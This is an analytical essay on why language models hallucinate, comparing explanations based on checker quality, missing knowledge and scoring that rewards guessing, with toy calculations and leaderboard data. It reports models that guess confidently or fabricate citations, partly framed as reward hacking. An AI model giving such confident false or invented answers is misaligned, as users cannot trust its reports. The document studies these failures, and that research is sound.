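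Recognising one's limits can also be easier than knowing the answer. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline to answer a question in the language, whereas a model that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be right. By the same reasoning, the schoolteacher's birthday is a fairly easy case for abstention, and the date of Curie's first Nobel Prize is a hard one because the model strongly associates the prize with 1911. Although recall failures are easier to turn into right answers, knowledge-gap errors may be easier to turn into "I don't know", which reverses the order that the mechanism view suggests.

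### A toy model of answering and abstaining

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the checker and the model's self-knowledge interact. Suppose that a checker approves true answers with probability *s* and false ones with probability *f*, and that abstaining earns a fixed reward *r*. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, training pushes it to answer whenever

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f* > *r*

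Suppose also that the model faces three groups of questions about the world. It has a 95 percent chance of being right on half of the questions, 60 percent on a quarter, and 10 percent on the remaining quarter. If it always answers, its error rate is

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.35

The table compares a perfect checker (*s* = 1, *f* = 0) with a weak one (*s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.7).

| Checker | Reward for abstaining | Can the model tell the groups apart? | Right | False | No answer |
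|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | Yes | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Perfect | 0.4 | Yes | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Perfect | 0.7 | Yes | 47.5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Weak | 0.4 | Yes | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Perfect | 0.4 | No | 65% | 35% | 0% |

With a perfect checker and a reward of 0.4 for declining to answer, the model answers only when it has more than a 40 percent chance of being right. It therefore stops answering the hardest group of questions, which removes nearly two thirds of the errors and lowers the share of right answers by only 2.5 points.

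The weak checker approves even answers from the hardest group 72 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7), so the model never abstains. This holds whenever *f* is larger than *r* and the checker approves true answers at least as often as false ones. A developer could compensate by raising the reward for abstaining, but to make the model abstain only on the hardest group, *r* must lie between 0.72 and 0.82, compared with between 0.1 and 0.6 with the perfect checker. When human raters judge the answers, *r* depends on how they react to an admission of ignorance. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, refusing to answer lowered raters' scores more than any kind of error did.

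The last row of the table represents the counterargument from the mechanism view. If the model can't tell the groups apart, it treats every question as having a 65 percent chance of a correct answer. That is above 0.4, so it answers everything, and 35 percent of its answers are wrong even with a perfect checker. Raising *r* above 0.65 would make it abstain on everything.

The calculation assumes that the model responds correctly to its rewards. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an agent that learns from a reward model while holding mistaken assumptions about how the rewards arise. Truthfulness is this agent's only stable behaviour if and only if the reward model approves truths more than half the time and falsehoods less than half the time. Without the mistaken assumptions, *s* would only need to be greater than *f*. The weak checker in the table meets only this easier condition, so an agent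 like the paper's could go on making things up even though true statements earn more reward.

### Dividing the gap between the two views

Now suppose the same model also starts at 65 percent accuracy on questions about a supplied document. The prompt contains the answers, so training can raise *p* itself instead of only teaching the model when to abstain. If training with a good checker raises *p* to 97 percent, the error rate falls to 3 percent. With a weak checker, the error rate on the factual questions stays at 35 percent, so the gap is 32 points.

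Replacing the weak fact-checker with the perfect one, still with *r* at 0.4, lowers factual errors to 12.5 percent. That closes 22.5 of the 32 points, so the verifiability view gets about 70 percent of the gap. The mechanism view gets the other 30 percent, which remains because the model still lacks some answers. But the division changes completely with the other assumptions:

- If the model can't tell the groups apart, the perfect checker changes nothing, and the mechanism view gets the whole gap.
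- If abstaining earns 0.7, factual errors fall to 2.5 percent, slightly below the rate for documents. The verifiability view then gets the whole gap, although the model gives far fewer right answers.

The division also depends on which change comes first. Suppose the model gets a document while the checker stays weak. Average approval rises by (*s* − *f*) for each unit of accuracy, so moving from 65 to 97 percent accuracy raises it by 0.064 with the weak checker, compared with 0.32 with the perfect checker. The weak checker still rewards careful reading, but only a fifth as strongly. If training with it therefore produced a fifth of the improvement, document errors would fall to 28.6 percent, and the mechanism view would explain only 20 percent of the gap. If training went on long enough to produce the full improvement, the mechanism view would explain the whole gap.

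No single percentage follows from the two views alone. A weak checker does more damage on factual questions, where it can remove the model's incentive to abstain, than on document-based tasks, where it only weakens the incentive to be accurate. This supports the verifiability view, but only where the model can detect when it lacks a fact.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

In the first row of the table, the checker is perfect and abstaining earns no reward, and the model's error rate is still 35 percent. This situation underlies a third view, from Kalai and colleagues (2025), that false statements survive later training because the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, abstaining is never the best choice. Even a random guess at a birthday has some chance of scoring, so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise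 identical model that admits when it is unsure.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

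On this view, unlike the verifiability view, raters who detected every false date would still leave the model guessing if they gave no more credit for "I don't know" than for a mistake. Yang and colleagues' experiment had nearly this design, since only correct answers earned a reward. The guessing view can also explain why the two kinds of error decline unevenly. The model has little need to guess when the answer is in the document, so the incentive to guess matters mainly for questions about the world and for documents that don't contain the answer.

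However, benchmarks affect model behaviour indirectly, by influencing which models and methods developers choose. Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not themselves cause hallucinations. Developers can evidently resist the pressure to score well, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored lower than o4-mini on plain SimpleQA accuracy. The argument applies most directly where the same right-or-wrong score is also the reward in reinforcement learning.

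### Stating the penalty

The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The model learns that it should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then pays on average when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A threshold of 50 percent means a penalty of 1 point, 75 percent a penalty of 3, and 90 percent a penalty of 9. Giving *t* points for abstaining and nothing for a mistake creates the same incentive, so *t* corresponds to *r* in the toy model when the checker is perfect.

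Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method has a model answer each question twice and abstain if it judges the two answers inconsistent. They applied it to four leading models of late 2025. The table gives results on SimpleQA when the prompt did not mention the scoring. The penalised score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

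| Model | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: with consistency check | Penalised score: normal | Penalised score: with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy fell every time, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the prompt stated the scoring, the check improved the results at every penalty. With no penalty, the model had to answer, so the researchers changed the method to choose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

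The experiment also supports part of the case against the guessing view. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The prompt stated the penalty, but that was not enough because the models overestimated how often they were right. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it can't show how well these models would judge their own knowledge after training under such penalties.

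Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be, so a test that states a threshold is less like normal use. They acknowledge, too, that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess". They point out in their 2025 paper that search doesn't remove the problem, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

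### Fabricated citations as a test case

If ignorance alone produced false statements, training that adds few facts should not greatly change how often a model makes them. Naboulsi (2026) tested this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* with 900 questions on law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. The twelve open model versions tested came from different stages of training, from pretraining to preference training or reinforcement learning.

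Fabricated citations rose from 4.8 percent in the pretrained models to 56.7 percent after later training. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the models with later training but slightly lowered it in the pretrained ones, a difference of 47.8 points. The rates may be too high because the automatic judge sometimes failed to find works that exist.

A model can almost never correctly cite an obscure work or a non-existent one, but an honest answer would differ between the two cases. Naboulsi therefore expected that, if training rewarded fabrication, fabrication would increase most where the incentive was strongest. Naboulsi did not find this pattern in the original twelve models or after adding three more. The test had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve models, and an 83 percent chance with fifteen.

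The study concludes that an incentive is possible but unproven. A model that has learned to follow instructions will supply citations when asked, even if no one rewarded fake ones, while pretrained models often don't follow instructions at all. The result is still evidence that ignorance isn't the whole explanation, because the later training presumably didn't remove the models' knowledge of the literature.

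Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. It scored the trained models' answers higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. In the toy model, such a checker has *s* equal to *f*, so the reward for answering doesn't depend on what the language model has learned.

### Demonstrations that go beyond the model's knowledge

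A model can also learn to guess during training before any checker has judged its answers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this explanation in a 2023 talk reported by the technology news site The Decoder. He compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of connected facts. Demonstrations mostly teach the model how to turn that graph into answers. If the graph links Star Wars to science fiction, an example question about the film's genre teaches the model to state what it has stored.

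But suppose that in another example a user asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never stored the answer, "Solo". The demonstration is correct, but the model learns from it to give a specific answer when it has no basis for one. Even a contractor who looked up every fact could write such examples, because contractors don't know which facts the model has stored.

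Schulman proposes including examples of expressing uncertainty in the demonstrations, so that the model learns how to do it, and then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to do it. The reward is the weak point of this approach. According to The Decoder, Schulman noted that a reward model built from rankings does not effectively indicate how much better or more correct an answer is, and that raters sometimes lack the information to verify a claim. His account therefore draws on both views, since missing facts create the problem and raters' limited ability to check makes it harder to correct.

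Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the idea by changing only how training treated questions the model could not answer. They gave Llama 2 7B trivia questions and sampled 12 answers to each from the pretrained model. The more of these were wrong, the more unfamiliar they considered the question. They then trained three versions on demonstrations:

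- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The random version matters most for the objection to the mechanism view. It shows that examples of abstention worked only when they were attached to questions the model could not answer. With those examples, the model could also distinguish new questions it could answer from ones it could not. So the model had some usable information about what it did not know, and ordinary demonstrations did not make use of it.

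Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Right answers earned 2 points and wrong ones lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, because a wrong guess scored no worse than abstaining. When abstaining had no penalty, the model increasingly abstained. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, answering earns 5*p* − 3 points on average, so it beats abstaining without a penalty only when *p* is above 60 percent. The checker had the right answers in both cases, and only the penalty for abstaining changed. This fits the guessing view and the first two rows of the toy model's table.

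Reward models can have the same problem. Kang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on another system's answers vastly overrated false claims on unfamiliar subjects. Its training data gave high scores to facts outside its knowledge, so it learned to score that kind of answer highly. They trained a more cautious reward model on answers from the pretrained model it was built from. Those answers were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects and had low scores. The table shows the share of true facts in the texts that models wrote after each kind of training.

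| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the cautious reward model stated at least as many true facts as the one trained on demonstrations alone, and far fewer false ones, so the improvement didn't come from making the texts empty. The toy model used the same *f* for every question, but these results suggest that *f* is highest where the reward model lacks the relevant knowledge. If the model in training is built on the same pretrained model, it will tend to lack the same knowledge. When a reward model scores a summary, by contrast, it at least has the source text as input.

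### When new facts damage old ones

Correct training examples that contain unfamiliar facts can also make a model worse at recalling facts it already has. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They used further pretraining to teach a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the details of 2,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about half of those 2,000 and tested it on the other half.

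Replacing the training questions for one type of fact, such as field of study, with questions about people the model had never encountered cut its accuracy on that type by more than half. Every test question concerned a fact from the earlier pretraining, so the errors were mostly recall failures, not knowledge gaps. Accuracy on other types of fact and on real-world questions also fell, though by less. A few unfamiliar facts did little harm alongside familiar facts of the same type, but severe harm when they were the only examples of that type.

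The researchers traced part of the damage to attention. After training on unfamiliar people, the model attended less to the name in the question, which is where recall normally starts. Forcing the attention layers to keep their original outputs reduced the damage, so the change in attention probably caused some of it. But the same constraint lowered accuracy by 3.67 percent when the model trained only on familiar facts. Putting familiar facts at the end of training was a simpler fix. When they made up the last 20 percent of the examples, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well.

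Dang and colleagues confirmed the main findings on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their study measured only accuracy and gave the models no option to abstain, so it doesn't show whether the models could have recognised their new errors. It does suggest that the harm goes beyond what Schulman described, because the models not only learned to answer without knowledge but also became less able to use the knowledge they had.

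Demonstrations could therefore produce an uneven reduction even without raters' comparisons. When a contractor summarises the Lisbon article, everything in the summary comes from a text that the model can also read, so the model learns to use the text. When a contractor answers a question from memory or a search, the model may learn to guess. InstructGPT's results fit this only in part. At the demonstration stage, its closed-domain errors fell sharply, but its share of true answers on TruthfulQA also rose. However, TruthfulQA is not a test of missing facts. A proper test would compare demonstrations that match the model's knowledge with demonstrations that exceed it, and measure both kinds of error after each.

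## Error rates in document-based summaries across model size and training

If closed-domain errors come from poor reading, larger models should make fewer of them even if raters get no better at checking. Leaderboards offer a rough test because they score many models on the same documents. On them, very small models make far more errors in summaries than larger ones. On short articles, however, error rates stop falling at a fairly modest model size, and some of the most capable models do worse than weaker ones.

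### How the automatic judges work

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, started its widely cited *Hallucination Leaderboard* in 2023. In the August 2025 version, each model had to summarise 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, using only the text provided. Vectara compared the models on the 831 documents that every model summarised. The median article was about 217 words long, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper written partly by Vectara staff.

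A classifier called HHEM, rather than a person, compares each summary with its article and gives it a score from 0 to 1. Vectara defines the hallucination rate as the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so the rate combines contradictions with unsupported additions.

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses longer texts. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind launches new AI fact-checking benchmark with Gemini in the lead*, the documents run to 32,000 tokens, or about 20,000 words, and the tasks include summarizing, answering questions and rephrasing. Several large language models judge each response, and the final score is the average of their verdicts.

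Both kinds of judge make many mistakes. Tamber and colleagues tested them on four collections of summaries that people had checked. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unfaithful summaries that a judge flags and the share of faithful ones that it passes, so guessing gives 50 percent. The public version of HHEM averaged 65.8 percent on whole summaries, and the best general-purpose model, GPT-4o, averaged 77.4 percent. According to Vectara's page, the leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM, which may do better.

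Such mistakes make models look more alike than they are. Let *e* be a model's true error rate, *s* the share of unfaithful summaries that the judge catches, and *f* the share of faithful ones that it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = *s* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *e*

Balanced accuracy is (*s* + 1 − *f*)/2, so *s* − *f* equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. If two models' true rates differ by 10 points, a judge with 65.8 percent balanced accuracy shows a difference of only about 3.2 points, and one with 77.4 percent shows about 5.5. This assumes the judge errs equally often on both models. If it tends to miss the kind of error that one model makes most, it can also rank the two models in the wrong order.

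Judging models often have trouble with additions that the article doesn't contain but that world knowledge supports. FaithBench, a set of 750 summaries of 75 difficult articles, gives these a separate label, "benign". No ordinary judge exceeded 68.8 percent balanced accuracy on FaithBench. Tamber and colleagues reached 84.0 percent with FaithJudge, which shows the judging model nine other summaries of the same article with people's annotations. Even FaithJudge flagged only 34 of the 84 summaries labelled benign, compared with 322 of the 396 that contained a contradiction or another unwanted hallucination. It also works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated.

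### Small and large models of one family

The table gives Vectara's hallucination rates from August 2025, in percent, for four families of open models. The columns show approximate size in billions of parameters.

| Family | 0.5 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 7–8 | 12–14 | 27–32 | 70–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 25.2 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | – |
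| Gemma 3 | – | 5.3 | 3.7 | – | 2.8 | 3.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | – | 20.7 | 7.9 | 5.4 | – | – | 5.0 |

The Qwen2.5 error rate fell by almost 90% between the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models. Better checking is unlikely to explain this, because a rater can check a summary of a 217-word article equally well whether a small or a large model wrote it. We would expect such a fall if the smallest models were poor at reading.

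The improvement stops beyond 7 billion parameters. A rate of 3 percent measured on 831 documents is uncertain by about 1.2 points either way, so the 72-billion-parameter model may not be worse than the 7-billion one, but it isn't clearly better. The articles may have become too easy to reveal differences between the larger models. For example, GPT-4 had a rate of 1.8 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo 1.9 percent, a difference of about one summary, whereas GPT-4 and an earlier GPT-3.5 differed by 29 points on OpenAI's internal test.

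Size also matters less than the table's first row suggests. The smallest Qwen3 model had an error rate of 3.7 percent, compared with 25.2 percent for a Qwen2.5 model of nearly the same size. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smaller Qwen3 models were trained on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation. If that explains the improvement, training on good examples helped the smallest model about as much as a tenfold increase in size. InstructGPT's closed-domain errors also fell sharply after training on demonstrations alone.

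Recall depends on size much more consistently. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5's accuracy on Natural Questions kept rising between 7 and 72 billion parameters, while its summaries did not improve. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar comparison for commercial models. Its December 2025 suite combines an updated FACTS Grounding with FACTS Parametric, 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory, all with answers in Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of acceptable responses on each for three large models and cheaper models from the same developers.

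| Large model / cheaper model | Grounding: large | Grounding: cheaper | Memory: large | Memory: cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 / GPT-5 mini | 69.6 | 58.3 | 55.8 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro / Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2 | 69.9 | 63.2 | 30.7 |
| Grok 4 / Grok 4 Fast | 54.7 | 43.1 | 58.6 | 15.8 |

The cheaper models scored 4 to 12 points lower when given a document and 33 to 43 points lower when answering from memory. This supports the mechanism view's prediction that model size affects recall more than reading, although the developers do not publish the models' sizes. The choice of questions probably exaggerates the contrast, because for the memory test Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that were difficult for a group of open models, which would tend to remove questions that weaker models can answer.

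Error rates rose for most leading models when Vectara switched to harder documents in late 2025. It replaced its 1,000 documents with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Rates were higher for longer articles and for more complex ones. Both views predict the effect of length, since a long document is harder for raters to check and gives a model more text to search.

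Some of the rise may be an artifact of the scoring. Vectara's new prompt limits a summary to 20 percent of the article's length, which allows 40 words for a 200-word article and 4,000 for a 20,000-word one. A longer summary is more likely to contain at least one error.

### Pretrained models and their trained versions

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of feedback training, because the leaderboards mostly score models that have already been through it. A direct test would compare a pretrained model with the same model after feedback training, using the same documents. Yao and colleagues made such comparisons for recall but not for summaries. They used SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of trivia questions, and had another language model judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

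| Pretrained model → trained model | Later training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | Demonstrations and reinforcement learning | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | Distillation | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → R1-distilled Llama-8B | Distillation | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
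| MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |

These models rarely gave more correct answers after training, which fits the claim that rewards seldom teach models facts they lack. But most of the training targeted mathematics, logic and programming, so the results are little evidence of what better fact-checking could achieve. Recall did improve when Yang and colleagues rewarded correct factual answers.

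The large declines probably do not mean that the models lost the facts. Yao and colleagues found that some models repeated the same flawed reasoning in different words, and some gave a final answer that did not match their reasoning. If a model's reasoning arrives at 1903 but its final answer is 1911, the mistake is not caused by how it stored the fact. Some of the lost correct answers may also have become abstentions rather than false statements.

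### Reasoning models that add to the document

Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported in 2025 that R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from the ordinary model V3, had a hallucination rate of 14.3 percent on the older set of short documents, compared with 3.9 percent for V3. This suggests that closed-domain errors are not only lapses of ability, since training a model to reason before it answers should then reduce them or leave them unchanged.

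Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* lists three more pairs in which the reasoning model did worse. In two of them the hallucination rate rose slightly, from 1.5 percent for GPT-4o to 2.4 percent for o1, and from 1.3 to 1.8 percent between two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the third it rose from 3.0 percent for Qwen2.5-32B to 16.1 percent for the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. QwQ's summaries averaged 202 words and Qwen2.5's averaged 68. If every word carried the same risk of error, the extra length would raise the rate from 3.0 to about 8.6 percent, so length could explain a little under half of the increase. Length can't explain why R1 had a higher rate than V3, because R1's summaries were shorter.

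Vectara first tested whether R1's reasoning was causing its errors. It gave V3 the reasoning R1 had written about each article and asked V3 for the summary. V3's error rate was 3.3 percent, slightly lower than without the reasoning, so R1's reasoning did not cause the same errors in V3. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate was 1.5 percent.

Five people then compared 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged only one of the two. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's, but 33 of R1's were benign, compared with 7 of V3's. For example, one article named the hosts of the television programme *Weekly Idol*, and R1's summary called the programme South Korean, which is true but not in the article. The same was true of the Nobel Prizes in the summary about Marie Curie's letter.

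Without the benign cases, the count is 13 for R1 and 12 for V3. Because Vectara chose pairs on which HHEM's verdicts differed, these counts don't estimate how often either model errs. They suggest that R1's extra errors were mostly unsupported additions, and that it contradicted its sources or invented things about as often as V3.

Results from other judges support this reading. Vectara also scored both models with pairs of large language models, following the FACTS method. These judges gave rates of 3.1 to 4.4 percent for R1 and 2.0 to 3.0 percent for V3, a much smaller difference than HHEM found, probably because they overlooked true information that the summaries added. A simple judge of this kind agreed with the human annotators on only 14 percent of R1's summaries, compared with the 8 percent that approving every summary would have given. HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88 percent,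 which is less than the 92 percent that flagging every summary would have given.

The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. HHEM rated o1 worse than GPT-4o, but the FACTS-style judges rated it better. A later version of R1 had a hallucination rate of 7.7 percent on Vectara's August 2025 table, about five times GPT-4o's 1.5 percent. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that, on a leaderboard that uses FaithJudge, the same R1 version had a rate of 9.8 percent and a GPT-4o version had a rate of 15.9 percent. FaithJudge uses different articles and tasks, so the judge may not be the only cause of the reversal.

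The judges agree that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is less faithful to source documents than the company's non-reasoning model GPT-4.1. HHEM gave o3 an error rate of 6.8 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1. On FACTS Grounding, where higher scores are better, o3 scored 36.2 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 45.6 percent. However, o3 did better when answering from memory, scoring 57.1 percent against 51.5 percent for GPT-4.1.

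Reasoning while answering doesn't always increase errors. On Vectara's short documents, GPT-5's error rate was 4.9 percent with minimal reasoning and 1.4 percent with high reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was nearly the same with and without extended reasoning (4.5 and 4.4 percent). Each of these comparisons changes only how much a single model reasons, whereas R1 and V3 also differ in training. In Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*, Ofer Mendelevitch of Vectara blamed the training, arguing that developers who train a model for one capability must take care to preserve its others.

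Several of the strongest models of late 2025 performed poorly on Vectara's newer, harder documents. Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent. The much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 percent. But the new prompt forbids inference and stored knowledge, so a model can break the rules by correctly inferring something the article only implies. On FACTS Grounding, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro ranked third and fourth of 15 models.

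The narrower mechanism view, that errors depend on whether a model follows the document or its stored knowledge, explains R1's summary errors better than a simple capability account. R1 seems to have drawn on stored knowledge when it should have kept to the text. Capability alone cannot explain these errors, because R1's training did not obviously damage its ability to read documents, and a model with more stored knowledge has more to add to a summary.

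The verifiability view can also accommodate R1 if it covers rewards as well as raters. A reward for a correct answer in mathematics doesn't depend on whether the model adds "South Korean" to a summary, so that part of the training does nothing to discourage such additions. This explains why reasoning training would fail to reduce them, but not why they increased.

### Why studies of reasoning and recall disagree

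R1's summaries scored worse than V3's on HHEM, but R1 recalled facts better. Yao and colleagues found that R1 correctly answered 28.5 percent of SimpleQA questions and 79.0 percent of TriviaQA questions, compared with 23.8 and 76.8 percent for V3. OpenAI reported the opposite pattern for GPT-4.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared the same two models and concluded that R1 hallucinated more. They found the same for QwQ-32B and for several models distilled from R1. Yao and colleagues also found that distillation tended to lower factual accuracy, so the two studies mostly agree on distilled models. They conflict mainly over models like R1, which were trained with both demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

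Differences between the tests explain much of that conflict. Yao and colleagues asked models for facts. Two of Li and Ng's three tests, TruthfulQA and the similar HalluQA, measured untruthful answers, and TruthfulQA concentrates on popular misconceptions. In their third test, models chose which of two candidate answers was correct. A model could become better at supplying obscure facts while becoming worse at rejecting myths or judging answers it is given.

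Abstention could also reconcile the results. Suppose V3 declined to answer 20 percent of SimpleQA questions and R1 declined 5 percent (these rates are invented). V3 would then have given false answers to 56.2 percent of the questions and R1 to 66.5 percent. R1 would have given more right answers and more false ones, so whether it appeared better or worse than V3 would depend on which a study counted.

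Li and Ng also offer a mathematical reason why reinforcement learning might cause errors. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and that the model is right with probability *p*. If *g* is the size of the push that a rewarded answer gives to the weights, the average push is *pg* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*g*². Relative to the square of the average, the variance is

*p*(1 − *p*)*g*² / (*pg*)² = (1 − *p*)/*p*

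This ratio is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right once in a hundred attempts. Training on hard questions is therefore very noisy. Training does not update a model that always gives the same wrong answer.

The argument better explains why false answers can survive reinforcement learning than why they would multiply. Li and Ng provide more direct evidence. They examined by hand 200 questions that V3 judged correctly and R1 did not, and found that most of R1's errors came from a false step in its reasoning. Long reasoning gives a model more chances to recall a fact, but also to make a mistake and build on it.

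### False answers and abstentions beside grounded scores

The table below shows the shares of SimpleQA responses that were right, wrong and unanswered, alongside the FACTS Grounding scores that Cheng and colleagues report. The SimpleQA figures are derived from the 2026 experiments by Kalai and colleagues, using prompts that did not mention scoring. All numbers are percentages.

| Model | FACTS Grounding score | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: no answer |
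|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 71 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 49 | 44 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 49 | 47 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 37 | 30 | 33 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16 | 21 | 63 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 21 | 77 | 3 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gave far fewer right answers than GPT-5, but also far fewer wrong ones, because it abstained on a third of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever abstained, but it made about as few false statements as Claude Opus 4.5 because it had stored or could recall many more facts. A drop in false statements can therefore come from more stored knowledge, better recall or more abstention, and only the first two increase the number of facts the model gets right.

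GPT-5 mini made far fewer false statements than o4-mini and scored twice as high on FACTS Grounding. One possible explanation is that some models are more careful about unsupported claims, with or without a document. Such caution would depend more on what training rewards than on what raters can check or what the model knows, so it would not fit neatly with either view. Two models are too few to establish this explanation, and they also differ in other ways.

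The same contrast appears between larger OpenAI models. On AA-Omniscience, a test of recall, Artificial Analysis reported 38.4 percent correct answers for o3 and 38.9 percent for GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning. Their memory scores in the FACTS suite were also within two points. Yet GPT-5 scored 69.6 percent on FACTS Grounding, compared with 36.2 percent for o3. Evidently a developer can nearly double a model's grounding score with almost no change in recall.

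Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory but 5 points lower on FACTS Grounding. Across all 15 models in the suite, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.33, which could be due to chance with so few models. If a single ability determined both kinds of error, the correlation should be much stronger.

### What the trends leave mixed together

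The weak correlation shows that the two errors can move separately, but not why. Developers rarely change one thing at a time. A new model usually comes with more parameters, different pretraining text, new demonstrations, more feedback and often more reasoning. Suppose that a tenfold increase in size lowers the error rate by *a* points, and a tenfold increase in feedback data lowers it by *b* points. If a developer makes both increases in each generation, then

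fall in the error rate per generation = *a* + *b*

A fall of 10 points could come entirely from size (*a* = 10, *b* = 0), entirely from feedback (*a* = 0, *b* = 10), or from any mix of the two. More generations following the same pattern would not separate the two effects, because each would give the same sum.

Comparing sizes within one family is better, since the developer probably trained all the versions in a similar way. The steep fall in error rates among the smallest Qwen2.5 models is therefore the best evidence here for a capability account. But models in one family can still differ in training, as the distilled Qwen3 models do. Comparing one model at two reasoning settings controls for training even better, because the weights presumably stay the same, but it measures the effect of reasoning, not feedback.

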